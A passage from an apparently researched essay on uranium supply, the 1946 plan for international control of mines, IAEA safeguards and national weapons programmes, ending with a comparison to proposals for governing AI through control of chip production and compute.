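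Production is still concentrated, though in different countries from those of 1946. Kazakhstan, Canada and Namibia mined 69 percent of the world's uranium in 2022. Kazakhstan's ore lies in sandstone, another rock that Butler and colleagues had thought generally unfavourable. Companies there usually extract the uranium by pumping a weak acid down a line of wells to dissolve it, then pumping the solution up through others. This method, in-situ leaching, now accounts for more than half of world output. The Congo, which supplied most of the uranium for the first bombs, no longer officially mines any.

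The United States has a great deal of uranium but mines very little. Its output more than doubled in 2025, to 1,388,000 pounds of oxide, according to World Nuclear News' *US uranium production up again* (2026). That is still about half of what the Army recovered, mostly from waste, from the Colorado Plateau during the war. American power companies find it cheaper to import uranium. Canada was the largest source for both American and European utilities in 2025, closely followed by Kazakhstan, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* (2026).

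Thorium has also proved plentiful, but there is little demand for it. Estimates put the world's resources at about six million tonnes. They are much rougher than the uranium figures because no commercial power station runs on thorium, so companies have no reason to explore for it. Groves had put India and Brazil's combined share of the world's supply at about 65 percent. They now have about a quarter of estimated resources, and Australia and the United States have roughly a tenth each. India has relatively little uranium and has planned since the 1950s to use thorium in its reactors eventually.

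The uranium boom is one reason thorium stayed unimportant. The machine Pike described to Acheson in 1950, which might have turned thorium into bomb material without natural uranium, was meant for a country short of uranium ore. The Atomic Energy Commission abandoned it a few years later, when American prospectors had found enough uranium to make it unnecessary. Most thorium mined today comes from monazite, which miners process for rare-earth metals, and they generally store the thorium as radioactive waste.

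## Why ore reserves grow with price

The geologists of the 1940s mostly counted reserves, which are a poor guide to how much metal is in the ground. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) treats reserves as a working inventory whose size depends on the metal's price, demand, taxes and the cost of drilling. A mining company drills until it knows of enough ore for its plans, and it has little reason to pay for more drilling to prove ore it won't mine for forty years.

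Copper is an example of how misleading the inventory can be. World reserves in 1970 were about 280 million tons. Mines have produced about 712 million tons since then, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. Even the 1970 estimate of total resources, which included undiscovered copper, was too low at 1.6 billion tons. Production since 1970 plus the reserves of 2024 comes to almost 1.7 billion.

Known reserves were an even poorer guide to future supply for uranium in 1945 than for copper, because people had searched for copper for thousands of years and hardly anyone had searched for uranium. The known uranium reserves largely reflected earlier demand for radium and vanadium. A careful geologist could add them up correctly and still have little idea how much uranium prospectors would find once governments wanted thousands of tons.

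### How rock becomes ore

Rock becomes ore when its metal sells for more than it costs to extract. Suppose mining and treating a ton of rock costs C dollars, the mill recovers a share R of the uranium oxide, and the oxide sells for P dollars a pound. The poorest rock worth mining then contains C ÷ (R × P) pounds of oxide per ton.

If C is $4 and R is 80 percent, a price of $10 a pound covers the cost of rock with half a pound of oxide per ton, a grade of 0.025 percent. At $20 a pound, the necessary grade falls to a quarter of a pound per ton. A cheaper process that cut the cost to $2 a ton would also halve the necessary grade. A valuable by-product lowers it too, as gold did on the Rand.

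A higher price also pays for exploration. Around 1946 the Geological Survey listed 2,800 tons of uranium in the Chattanooga shale of Tennessee. By 1962 geologists had outlined several million tons there, recoverable at $40 to $60 a pound, according to Brown, Hurst and colleagues in *Review of Thorium Reserves in Granitic Rock and Processing of Thorium Ores*. The estimate grew roughly a thousandfold because military demand had given people a reason to study low-grade rock.

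Exploration can increase reserves even if the price limit stays the same. Around 1973 the Nuclear Energy Agency estimated that the world had 866,000 tonnes of reasonably assured uranium available at under $10 a pound of oxide, about a third more than three years earlier. The comparison is rough because the dollar's exchange rate changed in between.

Reserves can also shrink. Florida's phosphate supplied about 20 percent of American uranium until the mid-1990s, when recovering it stopped being profitable, according to EnergyBC's *Supply of Uranium*. The phosphate then no longer counted as uranium ore, though it still contained uranium. World totals have also fallen because some countries tightened their reporting criteria or moved deposits into a higher cost category.

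### How much more uranium there is at lower grades

*World Uranium Resources* (Deffeyes and MacGregor, 1980) gives the best-known estimate of how the quantity of uranium varies with ore grade. Deffeyes and MacGregor examined whether uranium in the earth's crust follows a log-normal distribution, which looks like a bell curve when each step along the scale multiplies the grade by the same amount. On such a curve, most uranium is in rock of fairly ordinary grade, and mined deposits are in the thin tail at the rich end. They found that one curve could fit both the crustal data and the American mining record. Along the part of the curve that matters to miners, recoverable uranium increases about 300-fold for each tenfold drop in grade.

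Each ton of the poorer rock holds a tenth as much uranium, so getting 300 times the uranium means digging up 3,000 times the rock. Halving the grade would multiply the uranium by between five and six. If the cost of treating a ton stayed the same, doubling the price would therefore make between five and six times as much uranium worth mining.

The Geological Survey's figures from around 1946 show a similar slope, although two deposits are a poor test of the curve. Florida's phosphate was about a ninth as rich as the Colorado Plateau's carnotite ore and held 375 times as much uranium, while the curve predicts about 250 times. But this match depends on the Survey's low estimate for the carnotite. With Union Mines' estimate, the phosphate was about an eleventh as rich and held only 75 times as much uranium, while the curve predicts about 400 times.

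Deffeyes and MacGregor called their argument approximate. No rigorous statistical principle requires uranium to follow a log-normal curve. Uranium's very complicated behavior in rock and water produces many different kinds of deposit, and there could be little uranium at the grades between them. The curve also flattens near the grade of ordinary rock, so the 300-fold rule can't hold all the way down to that grade.

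The curve describes uranium in the ground, which people still have to find. Around 1980, in *The Future Contribution of Unconventional Sources of Natural Uranium to Nuclear Fuel Supply*, the OECD expected companies to discover and mine only part of the uranium in rock richer than 0.03 percent. Even so, it thought there was enough of this richer rock that companies would probably get little uranium from poorer sources for the next 40 years or so, except as a by-product or from old tailings.

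Official counts rise much less steeply with price than the curve suggests. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) reported 6.1 million tonnes of identified uranium recoverable at $130 a kilogram or less. For the start of 2023, it reported 7.9 million tonnes at $260 or less. Even with some years between the two counts, the increase is only about 30 percent, far short of fivefold. This is probably because few companies look for ore that would cost twice the going price, so much of it stays uncounted until the price rises.

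Lieberman's *United States Uranium Resources* (1976) gave a more pessimistic estimate, based on the American record of discoveries. About 98 percent of the country's uranium came from three districts, and Lieberman inferred from prospectors' results that little high-grade ore remained to be found. There could still be a great deal of low-grade uranium. There could also be rich ore elsewhere, because drilling in American sandstone provides only weak evidence about kinds of deposit that nobody there was looking for. Prospectors were already finding rich ore around the Athabasca Basin in Canada.

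### A hundred tons of uranium

Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. If all of it were uranium, that would be about 118 tons of oxide. The table shows how much rock would supply that much oxide if the mill recovered 80 percent of it. The last column shows how long the Rand's gold mills would have taken to crush the rock.

| Ore grade (uranium oxide) | Oxide in a ton of rock | Rock needed (tons) | Milling time on the Rand |
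|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 20 pounds | 15,000 | About 2 hours |
| 0.25% | 5 pounds | 59,000 | About 9 hours |
| 0.025% | Half a pound | 590,000 | About 4 days |

The times come from Press's *Production of Uranium from Gold Ore* (1950), which reported that 40 to 50 mines on the Rand had milled about 57 million tons of gold ore the year before. Even at the lowest grade, Groves's minimum stock would require only about 1 percent of that ore.

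South Africa could not actually have produced the uranium in four days. Its mills crushed rock for gold, and extracting the uranium required separate plants, which existed only as pilot plants in 1950. Some of the mines also had very little uranium. But the amount of rock was no obstacle, even for a country without gold mines, as the Soviet combine at Leninabad showed.

The amount of rock needed also depends on the recovery rate. A mill that recovered only 40 percent of the uranium would need twice as much rock as one that recovered 80 percent. Recovery matters more in very poor rock, where much of the uranium may be locked inside minerals that acid hardly dissolves.

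### The limits of very poor rock

Brown and colleagues, at Oak Ridge, tested how low a grade of rock could be worked. They ground up granite from many parts of the United States, soaked it in sulphuric acid and measured how much thorium and uranium came out. Uranium recovery ranged from 15 to 80 percent. For a plant treating 100,000 tons a day, they estimated that a pound of the two metals together would cost from about $30, for the Conway granite of New Hampshire, to $590.

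The Philipsburg granite, which they considered about average, contained 3 parts per million of uranium, and the acid extracted only 30 percent of it. Producing 100 tons of uranium would therefore take about 110 million tons of rock, nearly twice what the Rand milled in a year. Processing that much would take the plant about three years and more than 3 million tons of acid. At their cost of $4 to $5 a ton of rock, the total would be roughly $500 million, although the rock would also yield more than 400 tons of thorium.

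No mining company would have considered this in 1946, and most of the extraction methods that Brown and colleagues assumed were developed later. Still, $500 million is about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost, and an even smaller share after adjusting for inflation. Average granite would have been a terrible source of uranium for a bomb, but a rich country with nothing better could perhaps have used it.

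A power industry faces a stricter limit, because it has to get more energy from uranium than it uses to extract it. Today's reactors produce about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a kilogram of natural uranium. A ton of rock with 0.025 percent oxide would yield more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours, while crushing and grinding a ton of hard rock typically takes 10 to 20. A ton of the Philipsburg granite would yield only about 35. Mining the rock and making the acid would use up much of what remained after grinding, so ordinary reactors could gain little or no energy from the granite.

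Breeder reactors would change this calculation because they turn the plentiful uranium-238 into plutonium and use that as fuel. Brown and colleagues estimated that with an efficient breeder that used thorium, fuel from average granite would add only 0.2 to 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour.

### What a bomb programme can afford

As Brodie had argued, a weapons programme can tolerate expensive ore because it spends most of its money on other things. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on "special operating materials" at $103 million by the end of 1945. Even if uranium accounted for all of that, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford cost fifteen times as much. At ten times the price, the oxide would have added about 12 percent to the project's cost.

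Once the plants exist, ore is a larger share of the cost of each bomb. Oppenheimer estimated at the time that each further bomb might cost about $1 million. A bomb with 100 kilograms of uranium-235, the top of the published range, would need about $50,000 worth of Congo oxide, or more after losses in enrichment. At ten times the price, the oxide would cost at least half of Oppenheimer's estimate for the whole bomb. A government might think that cheap for a weapon that could destroy a city, though a mining company would not pay it.

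A nuclear power industry has to compete with coal and gas, and it needs far more uranium. The world's reactors would now use up Groves's 100 tons in about half a day. At $260 a kilogram, the upper limit in the latest Red Book count, uranium adds about 0.65 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. At ten times that price it would add 6.5 cents, and many power companies would choose another fuel.

People in the 1940s therefore had better reasons to worry about having enough uranium for power than for bombs. In 1946 Groves approved a proposal by the physicist Walter Zinn for a breeder reactor, largely because officials thought uranium was scarce. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Leads to Idaho*, Zinn expected weapons to get priority for the supply, so any other use would have to be extremely efficient. In 1948 Science News ran an article headlined *Uranium Is Too Scarce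 for Use as Source of Fuel*. The headline could have been true at 1948 prices even if there was enough uranium for thousands of bombs.

### When a scarcity estimate is sound

An estimate that uranium is scarce can be right for a given period, price and buyer. Over a few years, known deposits and existing mills limit how much uranium any buyer can get. The Rand, for example, took eight years to go from survey to production. By 1952 Congress was confident about the longer term. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1952) published a short report on raw materials that July, probably the one that Time magazine described. The committee concluded that, after several years of "lead time", the military could have as many bombs as it thought necessary.

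Over several decades, the price matters more. If nuclear capacity levels off after 2050, total demand could exceed the uranium identified so far between the 2080s and the 2110s, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025). This is a good reason to invest in exploration, but it does not mean uranium will run out, because companies would have decades to look for more.

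Groves separated deposits by time and cost, which was better than giving a single total. But he classed deposits that could be used only if cost were no object as ten years or more from use. A government that ignores cost can develop such deposits sooner, as the Soviet Union did.

The consultants' sentence about special geological conditions did not specify a period, price or buyer. It would have been reasonable advice to a mining company about the next few years. But the consultants used it to design controls meant to last a decade or two and to restrain governments that might pay almost anything for a bomb.

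## Whether plentiful uranium defeats control of mines

Plentiful uranium would have made the Authority's job much bigger and its control of mines less reliable. It probably would not have made the whole plan unworkable, because the Authority would also have controlled the plants that turn uranium into bomb material. The hardest problem would have been uranium in ore mined for other materials, since a gold or phosphate mine has a lawful reason to exist.

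### More mines and more governments

Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, argues that the planners of 1946 were wrong to think uranium was scarce. Because it was widespread, the Authority could not easily have controlled every production site, and governments would have had less confidence that nobody was running a secret programme. Ozga writes that scientists knew low-grade ore was common but thought only a revolution in extraction would make it a source of bomb material. That revolution took about a year, and by mid-1947 laboratories had a process that worked on the Rand's ore.

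The consultants could imagine an Authority running a few large mines. *Into the Cold War* reports that by 1959 South Africa alone had 26 uranium mines feeding 17 extraction plants. Hecht (2009) records in *Africa and the Nuclear World* that prospectors and small companies dug hundreds of mines on the Colorado Plateau. The Authority would have needed managers, guards and people to weigh and test the ore at all of them.

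Compensation would have been a bigger problem. To own the Rand's uranium in the ground, the Authority would have had to buy into gold mines whose gold was worth several times as much as the uranium. Each additional country with ore also meant another government that could refuse to join, and an agreement that leaves out one country with a large deposit is much less useful to the other members.

A large number of mines would not necessarily have made control impossible, however. In the 1950s the American government dealt with hundreds of uranium mines without owning them, because it was the only lawful buyer. The Authority would have had a harder task, since American miners wanted to sell their uranium, while a government that wanted a bomb would have wanted to keep its own.

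American officials who knew about the new discoveries still thought the plan could work. Ozga reports that they expected secret activity to become harder to identify as mining spread. Yet about ten years after the 1946 talks, analysts at the Atomic Energy Commission judged that control of current production would be "technologically feasible" once the plan was fully operating. Past production worried them more. Inspectors could estimate a reactor's past plutonium output only to within 5 to 20 percent, and checking an enrichment plant's past output was nearly impossible. A country could therefore hide bomb material it had made before the inspectors arrived, regardless of how much ore remained in the ground.

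### Uranium hidden in a lawful business

Phosphate fertiliser production can easily conceal uranium recovery. Fertiliser companies dissolve phosphate rock in sulphuric acid to make phosphoric acid, and most of the uranium in the rock dissolves too. To recover it, a plant mixes the acid with an oily solvent that picks up the uranium, separates the two liquids, and washes the uranium out of the solvent. The plant then makes fertiliser from the acid as usual, so it takes in the same rock and ships the same product whether or not it recovers the uranium.

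A plant that processes a million tons of Florida phosphate rock a year handles about 150 tons of uranium. A reactor run to make weapons plutonium produces a little under a kilogram from each tonne of natural uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which would take roughly 7 tonnes of uranium to make. That much uranium would pass through the plant in less than three weeks. If the plant lost a third of the uranium in processing, it would need about a month's supply of rock to recover 7 tonnes.

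Measuring the uranium would not reliably catch a diversion on this scale. The Rand produced about 5,000 tonnes of uranium in 1959, so a 1 percent error would be 50 tonnes, enough for about seven plutonium bombs. Ozga cites a nuclear plant of the 1940s that could not account for 1.1 to 2 percent of its monthly flow. A gold or fertiliser company has less reason to track its uranium, much of which goes out with the waste.

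### What the consultants could have replied

If only the Authority may extract uranium, inspectors can check a fertiliser works for extraction equipment instead of measuring the uranium that passes through it. A chemist could probably do this check by walking through the plant.

An aerial photograph would probably not reveal a few extra tanks inside a large chemical works, so someone would have to walk through the plant. The "red light" rule therefore still works when uranium is a by-product, but not with aerial photography, the cheapest way of enforcing it.

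Barnard and colleagues hoped that continuous surveys would reduce the need for access to countries, but by-product uranium tends to increase it. As surveyors find uranium in more kinds of phosphate, gold ore, copper ore and coal, they have to add more lawful businesses to the list of places to inspect. They could at least rank these businesses by how much uranium they handle, since a plant that handles 150 tons a year deserves far more attention than one that handles one ton.

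The consultants' proposal to leave hard-to-audit deposits unworked is reasonable where a deposit contains only uranium, but South Africa, where uranium occurs in gold ore, would not have closed its gold mines. Leaving the uranium in the waste would not remove the danger either, because miners would already have dug up and crushed the rock. It might have been safer for the Authority to extract the uranium itself at the largest works, even at a loss.

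The argument that holds up best is that nobody could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb. A fertiliser works can conceal only the start of a weapons programme, so a government would still have to hide a refinery and the plants that make bomb material. The consultants were thinking of a programme big enough to threaten other countries. They also expected the Authority to learn from its work with power companies who was using large amounts of electricity, as enrichment plants then did.

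This argument supports the plan as a whole better than it supports control of mines, because inspectors who miss uranium at its source get their warning later. The argument has also weakened since 1946 because gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, use only a few percent of the electricity that the porous-barrier method needs. Iran built centrifuge plants at Natanz and Fordow before declaring them to inspectors.

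Control of mines could therefore still have given early warning of many weapons programmes, but it could not have given the Authority the absolute control of uranium that the consultants wanted.

### Did the plan assume extreme scarcity?

Henry Sokolski, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, thinks the plan depended on a much stronger assumption about geology. In his lecture notes, the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), he writes that people in 1946 thought uranium was "extremely scarce" and so assumed that mining would be easy to control. He adds that the consultants thought that, with so little uranium, a nuclear power industry could grow only by turning uranium-238 into plutonium fuel.

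*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls uranium and thorium relatively abundant, and claims only that rich ore seems to occur in limited areas. It expects a shortage of plutonium and uranium-235 to delay nuclear power for several years, because the Authority would need time to make enough of them in its plants. It does not mention a shortage of ore.

Sokolski's description better fits some officials around the consultants, such as those who backed a breeder reactor in 1946 because they thought uranium was scarce. In later slides, *Early International Nuclear Controls*, Sokolski still lists uranium and thorium mining first among the dangerous activities but does not mention scarcity.

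The later uranium discoveries weaken the consultants' case but do not refute it. They would have refuted a plan that needed uranium to be extremely scarce, but the consultants relied on rich ore being confined to limited areas and had other safeguards.

### Where safeguards begin today

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert peaceful nuclear material to weapons. It owns no mines and, for most of its history, has inspected hardly any. As early as the 1960s, its rules excluded mines and ore-processing plants from the definition of a principal nuclear facility.

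The current rules come from INFCIRC/153, a 1972 model agreement for countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to build nuclear weapons. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints it. Paragraph 33 excludes material in mining or ore processing from safeguards. Under paragraph 34(c), full safeguards begin when uranium pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. In 1997 the IAEA published the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and access.

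| Material | Model agreement of 1972 | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ore, and material still in a mine or mill | No safeguards | Reports on the location, status and capacity of uranium mines and mills and on national output, with possible visits |
| Concentrate not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Reports of imports, and of exports to countries without nuclear weapons, except for non-nuclear uses | Reports of any site holding more than 10 tonnes of uranium, and of large imports and exports for non-nuclear uses |
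| Uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment, and later products | Full accounting and inspection | Wider access to the sites that hold it |

A country can have thousands of drums of uranium concentrate outside full safeguards. According to a 2015 Stimson Center article, the IAEA has gradually moved the start of full safeguards closer to the mine. It used to begin them at the output of conversion plants, which turn concentrate into the gas that enrichment plants use. In 2003 it moved the start back to uranyl nitrate, a purified liquid produced earlier in the process. At the refinery in Blind River, Ontario, full safeguards then began when workers added drums of concentrate to the production line, but they still did not cover the tens of thousands of drums in storage.

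Some mills now produce concentrate so pure that it may already meet the test in paragraph 34(c). *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate*, a paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, considers whether safeguards should therefore extend to some mines and mills.

The Additional Protocol already lets inspectors visit mines, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can take samples, examine production and shipping records, and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. But under the protocol, the IAEA must not check countries' declarations "mechanistically or systematically". In Australia, one of the largest producers, inspectors have visited about one active mine a year. An IAEA specialist described the goal as "reasonable estimates of the scale of production".

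Inspectors can compare even a rough estimate of production with other records. If a country's mines seem to have produced 100 tonnes of uranium but only 60 tonnes appear in its stocks, exports and refineries, inspectors can ask about the other 40. This comparison works with any number of mines, as long as inspectors know about them, but it would not reliably reveal a diversion of 7 tonnes.

By the end of 2025, 144 countries had a protocol in force. The IAEA has written that these include all countries with operating uranium mines, but that is not quite true. Brazil, for example, mines uranium and has not signed a protocol.

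One of the two main reasons for concentrating on enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical extraction of plutonium from used fuel) was how close these stages are to making a bomb. Under the model agreement, the IAEA must concentrate on material that someone could readily turn into a weapon and do as little checking as possible elsewhere. The agreement measures material in effective kilograms. One effective kilogram is 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

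The other reason was commercial. *Nuclear impacts* (Macfarlane, 2012) discusses Hecht's explanation that mine owners expected a growing market in fuel for power stations, and that treating uranium as an ordinary commodity suited them. South Africa had earlier won a place on the IAEA's governing board by arguing that producing uranium was a nuclear activity. Within about a decade, the rules treated uranium mines much like other mines. Hecht notes that as late as 1995, an American government report on proliferation listed no nuclear activities in Gabon, Niger or Namibia, which together mined over a quarter of the world's uranium that year.

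Later practice is therefore weak evidence that abundance defeated control of mines. Plentiful uranium probably made it easier for governments to leave mines alone, but plutonium would be closer to a bomb than ore is even if ore were rare. That practice is also fairly close to the Soviet position of 1946, when Gromyko argued that raw uranium was no danger without plants to process it.

### Four weapons programmes

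India, Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea each found enough uranium at home to begin a weapons programme. Ore shortages affected two of them, but mainly after they had learned to make bomb material.

India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. It had opened a uranium mine at Jaduguda in the late 1960s, and it has recovered uranium from the waste of copper mines. After the test, the main suppliers restricted nuclear sales to India. The restrictions affected its nuclear power stations most, and by 2008 many were running at about half capacity for lack of fuel. India kept making plutonium for weapons throughout this period. In September 2008 the suppliers agreed to let it import uranium, and critics objected that imports would free more Indian ore for bombs.

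Pakistan's mines produce only about 40 tonnes of uranium a year. An enrichment plant that left 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste could turn 40 tonnes into about 180 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about seven bombs at 25 kilograms each. Pakistan also needs natural uranium for the reactors that make its plutonium. Scarce ore has probably slowed the growth of Pakistan's arsenal, but the country has still built about 170 warheads.

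Iraq is the clearest case of by-product uranium. From 1984 to 1990 a unit at the Al-Qaim fertiliser complex extracted about 109 tonnes of uranium from phosphate, more than the 100 tons that Groves had considered the minimum stock for an atomic project. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site near Baghdad, but the rules did not cover ore processing. Iraq also bought uranium concentrate abroad. When the Gulf War began in 1991, it had plenty of uranium but had enriched very little of it, and none to bomb grade.

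North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of natural uranium, which the country mined itself. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the reactor and the plant that extracted its plutonium, but not the mines. North Korea later restarted the reactor and the plant, tested a bomb in 2006 and showed American visitors a centrifuge plant in 2010. Analysts estimate the output of its uranium mill at Pyongsan from satellite pictures of the mill's growing waste pile.

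Refusing to sell uranium to a country does little to stop it from building its first bombs, because a few dozen tonnes are enough for several weapons. By comparison, an average power reactor needs about 150 tonnes a year.

Each country could lawfully mine its own uranium, so these cases do not show that the 1946 plan would have failed. Under the plan, India would have committed a violation when it opened the Jaduguda mine, about seven years before its nuclear test. Pakistan's and North Korea's mines would also have been violations. To find Iraq's uranium unit, inspectors would have needed to enter a fertiliser complex or hear about the unit from the Belgian contractors who helped build it. But the other three governments might have tried harder to hide their mines if mining had been illegal, or might have extracted uranium as a by-product, as Iraq did.

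### Why governments rejected the plan

The Baruch Plan failed before anyone could see whether it would work with plentiful uranium, and most of the large post-war discoveries came later. American and British officials secretly knew about the uranium in Florida's phosphate and in the Rand, but the known causes of the failure were political.

The Soviet Union was working on its own bomb and did not want to preserve the American lead. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) emphasizes Stalin's refusal to limit Soviet sovereignty and the Soviet demand that the United States disarm before the Authority took over. The United States insisted on having working controls before it disarmed. The Soviet government also opposed penalties it could not veto, because it regarded the veto as its protection against a hostile majority.

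American confidence made compromise less likely. Baruch thought the United States could get its way by insisting. "After all, we've got it and they haven't," he said. The United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested one at Bikini Atoll on 1 July 1946, less than three weeks after Baruch presented the plan. Ozga concludes that neither side had the political will to accept the plan's terms.

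## The comparison between uranium and AI chips

The consultants of 1946 looked for something that every bomb project needed and few places could supply. Some people who want governments to limit advanced AI have chosen chips as the equivalent. Training an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make and ship.

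*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for concentrating on compute. Large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a particular buyer. Regulators can count chips and measure how much computing they do. A few firms dominate several steps of chip production. An appendix develops the comparison with uranium, which it calls suggestive but imperfect.

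### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip is a small piece of silicon with billions of switches on it. Companies that design these chips, such as Nvidia, usually own no factories and send their designs to a contract manufacturer, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines print the pattern for each layer with light. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns.

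The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into separate chips. AI processors handle data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so they need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. A cloud company or AI developer then installs thousands of these units in a data centre and connects them to work on one task together.

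The table gives the leading firms at three stages. The percentages are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

| Stage | Leading firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Only supplier |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% |
| | Samsung (South Korea) | 5.9% |
| | SMIC (China) | 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (South Korea) | 50% |
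| | Samsung (South Korea) | 33% |
| | Micron (United States) | 18% |

*Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026) reports that ASML has no EUV machines left to sell until after 2028. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (Euronews, 2026). *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) adds that the company is considering a further expansion.

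The chipmaking shares are estimates from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). They cover chips of every kind, including those in phones and cars, so they do not measure each company's share of AI chips. TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher.

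For memory, Samsung's share comes from Jie (2026), *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*, and the other two firms' shares come from EconoTimes, *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Their ranking can change quickly. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. For a control system, the number of firms that can make the memory matters more than which one leads, and three firms still account for nearly all of it.

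The remaining stages involve some of the same companies. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging as well as the chipmaking. Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, but Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design their own and run many of the largest data centres.

### Proposals to control chips

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by other means, threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI.

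Under the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a seller would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and owners would report any resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would verify that owners had scrapped obsolete ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, in case a conflict cuts off supplies from Taiwan. That would mean more factories to watch, so their scheme depends more on tracking chips than on keeping production in a few places.

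*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies much more on concentrated production. It proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, to set safety standards and check that countries follow them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would back up the agency by barring members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed its checks. Members would first register every advanced chip, then audit the records, then require security features on the chips, and finally withhold chips from countries outside the system.

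Belfield thinks a small group of countries could do this, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from as few as six companies could start the register: Nvidia, TSMC (the only contract manufacturer among them), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Countries without chip factories would have a reason to join, since membership would let them buy chips. The 1946 plan was more demanding for countries with uranium, which would have had to give up control of a resource they already had.

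*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The agreement would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. Training with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit would have prohibited its training.

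To enforce this, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and allow no more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly half its maximum, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval and about two years to reach the prohibited level. A thousand H100s, worth about $31 million, could reach the prohibited level in under two weeks. Almost any government could afford that, so the agreement would depend on inspectors finding small groups of chips.

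*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a simpler idea, a worldwide moratorium on the production of new AI chips. Barnett and colleagues think this is feasible because only dozens of highly advanced chip factories exist, and these are expensive, large and fragile. Rival governments could check a shutdown for themselves with satellite images and measurements of electricity use. The moratorium would be more useful the sooner it began, because Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

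In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose combining many of these measures, including production caps. They look for chokepoints where chips leave the factory, where dealers distribute them and where users get access to them. Production caps would probably cause the same quarrel as the uranium quotas did in 1947.

### The 1946 argument with chips in place of ore

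The chip proposals differ in their aims, but their common reasoning follows the steps of the 1946 argument closely:

1. Nobody can train the most capable AI systems without a very large amount of compute.
2. Only a few companies can make the chips that supply it, or the machines that make those chips.
3. Governments therefore have relatively few factories and data centres to control.
4. A small group of governments can therefore track the chips, ration them or stop their production.
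5. Once they do, an unregistered cluster of chips or an unauthorised factory is a violation in itself.

The first step is less certain for AI than it was for bombs. The consultants could rely on physics, whereas the case for compute rests on a pattern in past results. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests. This suggests that more compute makes better models, but it does not show the minimum compute a dangerous model would need. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what level of compute the danger begins, so they set their limits low.

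Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Better bomb designs can save uranium too, but no design works without fissile material. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips. By contrast, the consultants expected their plan for atomic energy to eventually leave no secrets. Belfield accepts that the case for chip controls would be much weaker if extra compute stopped improving models, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

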